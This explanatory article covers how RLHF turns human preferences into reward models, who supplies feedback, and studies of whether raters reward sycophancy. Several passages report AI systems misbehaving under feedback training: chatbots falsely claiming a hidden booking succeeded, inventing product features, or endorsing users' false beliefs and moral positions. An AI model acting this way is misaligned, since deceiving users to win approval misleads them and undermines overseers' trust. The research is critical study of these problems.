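# Engagement signals and flattery in reward modelling for RLHF

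## How human judgements become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model on people's opinions of its output. Developers use it mostly on chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. People compare answers and pick the ones they think are better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and the developer then trains the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The method suits tasks where a good answer is easy to recognise but hard to specify. People sometimes pick an answer because it agrees with them or praises them, and training on those picks can make the model do this habitually, a known side effect that researchers call sycophancy. Flattery, meaning unearned praise, is one form of it.

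### From raw text to ranked answers

A chat model begins with pretraining. Developers run a neural network over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts well which word or fragment of a word comes next. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush and then continued with text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. A model that had also gone through the later stages of training gave the name and the dates in two sentences and stopped.

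The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the same next-word training but switches to a small, chosen set of prompts (what a user types) paired with good answers. The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe hiring about 40 contractors, whose written answers supplied much of the material for this stage, some 13,000 prompts in all. What comes out is the base policy. A policy is a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability, and the base policy is the chat model as it stands just before reinforcement learning. (Engineers also speak of a "base model", by which they mean the raw pretrained network.)

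Annotators, people paid to judge answers under written instructions, then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts produced a large amount of preference data, or records of which answer a person chose over another. The annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such an open-ended task. When criteria conflicted, the researchers put helpfulness to the user first in the training data, but asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished model. The reward therefore reflected a somewhat different standard from the final evaluation.

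### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The preference data contain no correct scores, only winners and losers, so the developer needs a formula that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

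$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' Elo points to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is −ln σ(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.

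Suppose now that a user states something false, that one answer agrees and another corrects it, and that raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The best-fitting reward difference is the one for which σ equals 0.55:

$$r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}} = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

With a reward difference of 0.20, the average penalty per comparison is 0.688. With no difference it would be 0.693, and with a difference of two points it would be 1.03, because the model would then assign a low probability to the choice made by the 45% who chose the correction. So the fit settles at 0.20. The reward gap is the average of such differences over many prompts with false claims, which equals the mean reward of answers that agree with the claim minus the mean reward of answers that correct it.

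The reward score does not show how raters' preferences arose. It would be the same if every rater was nearly indifferent, if 55% felt strongly one way and 45% the other, or if some raters failed to spot an error. The absolute level of the scores is also meaningless, because adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the model's predictions about which answers raters prefer. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

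A reward model rarely sees the same pair often enough to estimate what percentage of people prefer each answer, so it has to generalise from whatever the winning answers have in common. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models generalise to new annotators by splitting their annotators into five groups, training on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators they had trained on and 69.6% of those by the held-out group. That is decent transfer, at least among people who had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions.

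### The training objective

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The policy writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The goal is to find the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

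where *x* is the prompt and *y* the answer. The first term is the average reward of the answers the policy gives. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has drifted from another: take each answer's probability under the new policy, divide it by its probability under the base policy, take the logarithm, and average over the answers the new policy gives. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become twice as likely costs about 0.07 points of reward, and one that has become a thousand times as likely costs about 0.69.

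Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for penalising the policy as it moves away from its starting point. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the sort that the reward model was trained on, where its scores can be trusted to some degree. Neither reason is specific to sycophancy. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it slows a move towards honest correction as much as a move towards flattery.

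The symbol β is used in this literature with two opposite meanings. Lambert and Ouyang and colleagues multiply the penalty by β, so a large β means a cautious policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, divide the penalty by β, so a large β means strong optimisation pressure. They prove that under such pressure a small tilt in the reward can grow into a larger one in behaviour.

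### Where the method came from

Before RLHF was applied to chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and Atari players on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula and trained the policy on it at the same time. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

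Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using almost 65,000 comparisons. Their annotators preferred the resulting summaries to ones the posters had written, partly because the trained policies wrote longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over one with supervised training alone. This is an early and harmless case of a policy learning to produce something that raters like but that is not quite what the researchers wanted.

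Ouyang and colleagues applied the procedure to general instructions with InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The team cautioned that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than to human values in general. OpenAI used the same methods for ChatGPT later in 2022, with small changes in how it collected the data.

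### Rewards that do not come from people

In production, developers repeat the training pipeline, whereas the textbook version runs once, from pretraining to a finished policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that developers keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the test prompts, and that RLHF is better thought of as a continuing process. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, a technique called direct preference optimisation.

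The bigger change is in where the reward comes from. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer by comparing it with a known solution or running tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the result of that check as the reward, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so it needs no reward model, as *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) explains. For answers that no program can check, developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have a language model (an AI judge) score answers against it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) counts this as a third kind of reward, alongside human feedback and automatic checks.

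Lambert therefore treats RLHF as one component of post-training, which covers everything after pretraining. Newer, verifiable rewards have not replaced human preferences. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made verifiable rewards famous, finished its training with a round that combined them with preference reward models for general questions. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that preference models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check. Feedback on a business plan or advice about a quarrel has no such outcome, and these are also the conversations in which users may most want to hear that they are right.

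### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating the user when the facts or the user's interests call for correction or doubt. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5. A model that answers 6 to a neutral question but tells this user 5 is being sycophantic. Agreeing would have been warranted if the user had said 6. A model that answers 5 whoever is asking has made an arithmetic error, and one that replies "I can see how you got there, but it's 6" is only being polite. To separate error from sycophancy, Vennemeyer and colleagues count only questions that the model gets right when no user has offered an opinion.

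Researchers disagree on how broadly to define sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues define it narrowly, as the rate at which a policy endorses a false belief conveyed by the prompt, so they can measure it and prove theorems about it. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a wider definition that does not depend on a factual mistake. It has three conditions: the user signals a belief, preference or self-image; the answer shifts towards it; and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. Warmth or agreement alone does not qualify. The wider definition fits personal advice much better, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it.

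*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also points out that a model can praise users without agreeing with them, and vice versa. Vennemeyer and colleagues found one pattern of activity inside models that goes with praise and another that goes with agreeing to false claims. Strengthening either pattern changed the corresponding behaviour and barely affected the other. A developer who trains away false agreement may therefore still have a model that flatters users.

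Politeness is the hardest of these to separate in practice. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing ones that said yes. A language model rewrote the comments to acknowledge the poster's point of view while keeping the verdict, which survived in 97.9% of cases. The rewrites scored as markedly more sycophantic on common measures. Yet 200 participants rated rewrites of this kind 1.5 points higher than the human originals on a seven-point scale, including when they thought the poster was in the wrong. When the original comments were written by a model, the gain was only 0.13. People may therefore prefer a warmer answer without wanting to be told they are right, and these two preferences can't be distinguished from a record of their choices alone.

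### Approval ratings and engagement signals

Users' reactions to a product are far more plentiful than annotators' judgements, but users don't follow instructions as annotators do. An approval rating is a user's explicit positive or negative reaction to one answer, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. An engagement signal is any record of how users react to a product or keep using it. This includes approval ratings as well as behaviour that users never meant as feedback, such as how long a conversation runs or whether the person comes back the next day. Search engines used clicks to rank results well before anyone applied RLHF to language models.

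Engagement signals can enter through the training reward or through the decision to release a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes scoring answers on several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like them, and says that the relative weights shape the model's behaviour. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. To help decide whether to release a model, OpenAI runs A/B tests in which a small share of users try it, and looks at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because a user who wrongly believes that 18 − 12 is 5 may well give one to a model that agrees.

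## Who gives the feedback and how it is recorded

A developer can collect judgements of a chat model's answers from people it pays, from volunteers on a public website or from its own customers. These groups know different things and have different reasons for responding, and a reward model trained on their judgements will learn their blind spots as well as their good sense. Five sources are common.

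| Source | Question they answer | What they can check | How often they respond | Form of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators under written guidelines | Which answers best meet the developer's criteria? | The text, and facts if they have time to look them up | On every item they take on | Ranking or comparison, sometimes with scores |
| Crowdworkers playing the user | Which of two replies is more helpful and honest? | The text, and whether it fits the request they made | At every turn | Comparison |
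| Voters on comparison sites | Which of two unnamed models answered better? | The same, plus anything they choose to look up | When they feel like voting | Comparison, tie or "both are bad" |
| Product users who react | None in particular | Whether the answer suits their purpose, and sometimes whether it worked | Rarely, often on under 1% of answers | Yes/no |
| Product users' behaviour | None | Not applicable | Automatically, for every user | Count or yes/no |

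### Annotators with written guidelines

InstructGPT is a useful historical example because OpenAI published part of its instructions for annotators. Ouyang and colleagues report that an annotator read a prompt, usually submitted by a customer, and scored each answer from 1 to 7. The annotator ticked yes/no boxes for faults such as harmful advice, then ranked the answers from best to worst. Annotators could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room and skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear.

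In the published excerpt of the instructions, a good answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" refutes the false premise, and "It's not totally clear" counts as misleading. When criteria conflict, the annotator should usually prefer the more truthful and harmless answer, unless the other is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside high-stakes fields such as medicine and law. For borderline cases, the instructions suggest asking which answer you would rather receive from a customer assistant, which leaves the decision to personal taste.

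Because these rules applied only to the final evaluation and helpfulness came first in training, a wrong answer that pleased the user could more easily be preferred in the training data.

Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors answered a survey about themselves. About three quarters of respondents were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. The contractors had to guess the preferences of customers they had never met. The researchers stopped asking them whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because that required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer.

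Newer projects add checks. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of comparisons, three to five annotators judged each pair independently, and the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most. The guidelines included fact-checking and banned the use of language models. The researchers also discarded a pair if even one annotator declared that neither answer was valid. This filtering makes the data cleaner, but it must also remove some real disagreement.

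### Crowdworkers who play the user

Anthropic collected feedback more loosely for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). A crowdworker wrote a message to the model, saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers could also show how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal.

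Anthropic told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" but otherwise largely left them to decide what helpfulness meant. It selected them for the quality of their writing, on the theory that people who hold interesting conversations also judge answers well. The workers' choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers expected little fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Since a link takes only a few seconds to check, subtler falsehoods probably got through even more easily.

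### Voters on public comparison sites

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a free website, make the same kind of comparison without pay or instructions. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because they could not hold so many strangers to one grading standard. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. The total had passed three million when *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) appeared.

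Comparisons are also less sensitive to changes in raters' standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Yet in 2024 the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of decisive votes. People who give a thumbs-up also judge the answer by their own standard, with no second answer to compare it with, so a developer who pools thumbs from different years may be mixing different standards.

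### Reactions and behaviour inside a product

Product users seldom rate responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot gave hearts to roughly 0.1% of the model's messages. A popular product still gathers plenty of ratings at these rates, but a missing rating is hard to interpret because users may leave without rating whether they got an excellent answer or gave up.

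Users reveal more in their next messages. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, the user retried a request with feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Nam and colleagues saw a similar imbalance among the Google developers, with about 7% of messages negative in tone and 1% positive.

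Behavioural signals require no effort from the user, since software can count messages and record who comes back the next day, but the counts are hard to interpret. In the Google data, conversations with a negative tone ran to about ten turns, positive ones to six and neutral ones to four. A reward for longer conversations would therefore have favoured frustrating the user, at least in that product. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as return visits are much harder to model than a reaction to a single message. Someone who comes back on Tuesday may have read twenty answers on Monday, and nobody can tell from the visit alone which of them mattered.

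### The case for asking users

Annotators rate answers to other people's questions using the developer's guidelines on what makes a good answer. Han and colleagues regard this as the central weakness of ordinary RLHF, because the people who write and follow the guidelines may not want the same things as the people who use the product.

Jin and colleagues had a language model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their past conversations. About 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow, while 50% favoured long answers and 36% short ones. An annotator who sees only a single prompt and a guideline can't tell which kind of user wrote it. WildChat requests were also more varied than those in Anthropic's crowdworker dataset, and slightly more varied than those in another annotated collection.

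Users can sometimes test an answer, too. One of the Google developers wrote, "Thanks, that fixed the build error", which an annotator could have known only by running the code. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that user feedback also costs providers nothing and could let them train continuously without paying for labels.

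Attempts to learn from users' written complaints have had mixed results. Jin and colleagues improved a model's ability to follow instructions and suit individual users, but found they had to filter the data for quality. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got better answers to short, tidy questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

### Where user ratings mislead

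People who react to an answer are not a random sample of those who read it. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations where users bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing, and that users often leave one to end a chat warmly. If people with a minority opinion react more often, they can supply most of the labels. Suppose 10,000 people receive an agreeable but wrong answer, which 4,000 like and 6,000 do not. If 1.5% of the first group press thumbs-up and 0.5% of the second press thumbs-down, the developer sees 60 positive ratings and 30 negative ones, an approval rate of 67%. If the reaction rates were swapped, approval would be 18%. The developer could not tell from the ratings alone which case applied.

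Users also rate an answer before they have experienced its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated a shop where a chatbot could see the product details and the customer could not. In one example, the customer needed 8K resolution. None of the three products had it, but a chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the chat claimed that two of them did. The researchers scored the real benefit to the customer as −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest available price. During training, satisfaction rose while real benefit fell below zero. A language model played the customers, so the size of the effect among real shoppers is an open question.

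*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs ratings that real users gave to conversations with Claude. It uses a classifier to find conversations in which the model might distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming that strangers were persecuting them. Users gave these a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. The share was also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but far below average where they had acted on the model's advice or moral verdicts in ways they often said they regretted. The ratings therefore reflected harm that users noticed before rating, but not regret that came later. The evidence is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

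Users cannot see everything a model does. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users who wanted to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool returned an error that the users could not see, and they tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. More careful users would not have solved this, because the error was hidden from them. An annotator would have the same trouble unless the developer supplied a log of the tool's output.

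Some people rate strategically. Liu and colleagues looked at conversations collected through Chatbot Arena and found users praising harmful answers to encourage the model to go further. Prompts that led to praise there scored lower on a standard quality rubric than randomly chosen prompts. In WildChat, where people mostly used ChatGPT for everyday tasks, the prompts that led to praise had the highest quality. Praise can therefore mean different things depending on why people use the site. Chiang and colleagues look for suspicious voters by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same models. That should help against someone trying to rig a ranking, but it would probably miss a user who sincerely wants a harmful answer.

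### Raters who wrote the prompt

InstructGPT's annotators mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, while Anthropic's crowdworkers, Arena voters and product users judge answers to their own. People who write their own prompts know what they meant to ask, which is an advantage, but they may also believe any mistakes in them.

Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why a rater might choose an answer that endorses a false claim. The answer may seem kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who knows the claim is false. Or the rater may believe the claim. Independent raters can be swayed by kindness too, but they should be less likely to believe the claim than the person who made it.

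An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of raters could matter. Suppose one person in ten holds a certain misconception. People who hold it choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses that answer 30% of the time. If the people who sincerely state the misconception in their prompts also judge the answers, they choose the agreeing answer in 80% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its reward is then higher than the correction's by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. Raters drawn at random would choose the agreeing answer in 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35% of comparisons, so the correction's reward would be higher by ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62.

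Shapira and colleagues conjecture on these grounds that RLHF yields more sycophantic reward models and policies when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. They did not test this, and nobody appears to have published a test since. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It compared three preference datasets, including Anthropic's and Chatbot Arena's, found that the preference for validating answers varied between them, and concluded that this preference depends partly on who the raters are and what instructions they receive. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of raters writing their own prompts.

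A direct test would have the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters choose between the same answers, fit a reward model to each group's choices, and compare the reward gaps. The prompts would need to come from people with real questions, because a paid crowdworker may type a false claim without believing it and so have no mistake of their own to defend.

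## Whether raters reward agreement

In most of the preference data that researchers have examined, raters choose the more agreeable of two answers slightly more often than the less agreeable one. Often the user was right, so the agreeable answer was also the correct one. The preference for agreeable answers is much stronger in some kinds of conversation and almost absent in one large dataset. This evidence supports a weaker claim than the common explanation of sycophancy, which is that raters like answers that agree with the user and training passes this taste on to the model.

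### The first analysis of preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, argued early on that raters were partly to blame for sycophancy. The Anthropic team first tested five chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now long out of date. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected. All five models had been trained on human feedback, so the researchers then asked what the raters had been rewarding.

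They drew 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the published version of Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was less assertive and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the crowdworker's choice from the features:

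$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is +1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight α<sub>i</sub> measures how much the feature counts. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the reward difference written as a weighted sum of named features. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

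No single feature moved an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points from 50%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. So if two answers were otherwise alike, a crowdworker would pick the one that matched the user's views at most about 56% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24.

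The regression has one weight for agreement, averaged over all prompts, whether the user was right, wrong or only expressing a taste. The weight therefore does not measure how much of the raters' preference for agreement was a preference for sycophancy.

### Corrections against persuasive falsehoods

To find out what happens when the user is definitely wrong, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from either TruthfulQA, a test built on popular falsehoods, or a podcast that debunks wellness fads. They generated the rest with GPT-4. They then sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each one being true.

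Each misconception had three possible replies. A short correction only told the user they were wrong, while a helpful correction also explained why. The sycophantic reply agreed with the user. To make it as convincing as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the short correction, which gave no reasons, for 95% of the misconceptions. The helpful correction is a fairer comparison, because a correction without reasons is a poor answer even for a reader who doesn't mind being contradicted. The model usually scored the helpful correction above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

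Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each sycophantic reply with a helpful correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. None of them had stated the misconception themselves, so their mistakes probably came from not knowing the answer. The test could not measure whether people who hold a misconception are more drawn to a reply that agrees with it.

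### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues put raters closer to the position of a product user in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They asked people to rate replies about a dispute they had taken part in or imagined taking part in.

The team first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done, counting replies that explicitly approved of the user's action as a share of all replies that took a clear side. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Overall, according to the abstract, the models approved "49% more often than humans".

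The 49% is a gap in percentage points, although the wording "49% more often" suggests a ratio. The paper measures the gap on general requests for advice, and gives it as 48% in the main text. According to the counts in the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people approved in 369 of the 943 replies that took a side, or 39%. The models' approval rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged 87%, about 2.2 times the human rate. A rate 49% higher than the human rate would be only 58%.

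These rates also exclude replies that the AI judge classed as neutral or only implicitly approving, which made up 68% of the human replies and between 57% and 86% of each model's. Including them in the total lowers explicit approval to 12% for people and an average of 25% for models. Models still approve explicitly about twice as often as people, but the gap shrinks to 13 percentage points.

*AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill on chatbots and children, misapplies the 49% figure to deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour. The *Science* paper gives no human rate for comparison on its collection of statements about harmful acts, where the models approved in 47% of the replies that took a side.

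The evidence about raters comes from three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had found the poster at fault, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. One also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own to a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the estimated effect of approval in points, on scales from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust).

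| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
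| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effect extended beyond questionnaire answers to a letter that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. A warmer tone did not change the effect on participants' judgement of the dispute. Participants rated a reply more highly if they thought a person, rather than an AI, had written it, but it did not sway them more.

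The effect on ratings was smaller than the effect on beliefs. In the live chat, the confidence interval around the 0.46-point difference in quality implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a randomly chosen participant from the approving chat would give a higher rating than one from the disapproving chat about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. This difference is modest, but the ratings are much closer to what a thumbs-up records than an annotator's comparison is, because participants were rating one conversation about their own affairs straight after it ended.

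The experiments' weak point is that they compared approving replies only with disapproving ones. The disapproving chatbot was told to regard the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Because the researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous conflicts for the live chat, this chatbot must sometimes have been wrong, and participants who marked it down may have been right to do so. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments show that people prefer an adviser who takes their side to one who takes the other side, but not how people would rate a fair assessment. Participants also only predicted that they would come back, and the experiments did not test whether they did.

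### Warm wording in preference data

Some of the same researchers had already looked for this taste in preference data. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as doing too much to protect the user's "face", sociologists' term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. A model can protect face by praising and reassuring the user, or by avoiding anything that sounds like a challenge. In one test, the team gave 11 models both sides of moral conflicts, each told in the first person. In 48% of conflicts, the models told both the wronged party and the wrongdoer that they were not at fault. A model that merely had unusual moral standards would have sided with only one of them.

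The first version of that paper, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), compares the preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three public preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect, hedged language. They were no more likely to accept a user's questionable premise, or to suggest coping with a situation the user could change.

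Validation and hedging are mostly matters of wording, so these data show raters rewarding a gentler tone. This fits the earlier finding that people like receptive replies even when the verdict goes against them. The data don't show raters rewarding answers that accept a bad premise, which is a matter of substance, although a sample of this size could easily miss a difference of two points. The later version concludes that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that the differences it found across four datasets were statistically significant but small.

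### Separating warranted agreement from unwarranted

Bhattacharjee and colleagues set out to measure separately what the earlier studies had combined. They count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. They all did the work at Meta, which trains chat models and so has an interest in how much human feedback is blamed. They published their code. They trained no models in this part of the study, so it describes raters' choices but doesn't directly show what a reward model would learn from them.

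The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four answers. The researchers kept the 41,783 examples in which the user made a claim. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, gave each claim a label such as valid, invalid, contested or unsupported. It then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The judge matched human labels about 92% and 93% of the time on two sets of examples, 398 in total.

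Their main measure is a margin, calculated as the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. In the remaining 39.6% the two answers were equally agreeable. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets and made up almost 70% of comparisons in Community Alignment. The table gives the overall margins and some narrower ones.

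| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the margins on valid claims are higher than the margin on invalid moral claims, as they should be if sensible raters like agreement more when the user is right. In Chatbot Arena, the largest margin in the table, +23.4, is instead for answers that validate a moral position the AI judge considered wrong. On a yes-or-no measure of unwarranted agreement, the preferred answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena were only slightly more likely than the rejected ones to show it, and in Community Alignment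 the two were almost equally likely to.

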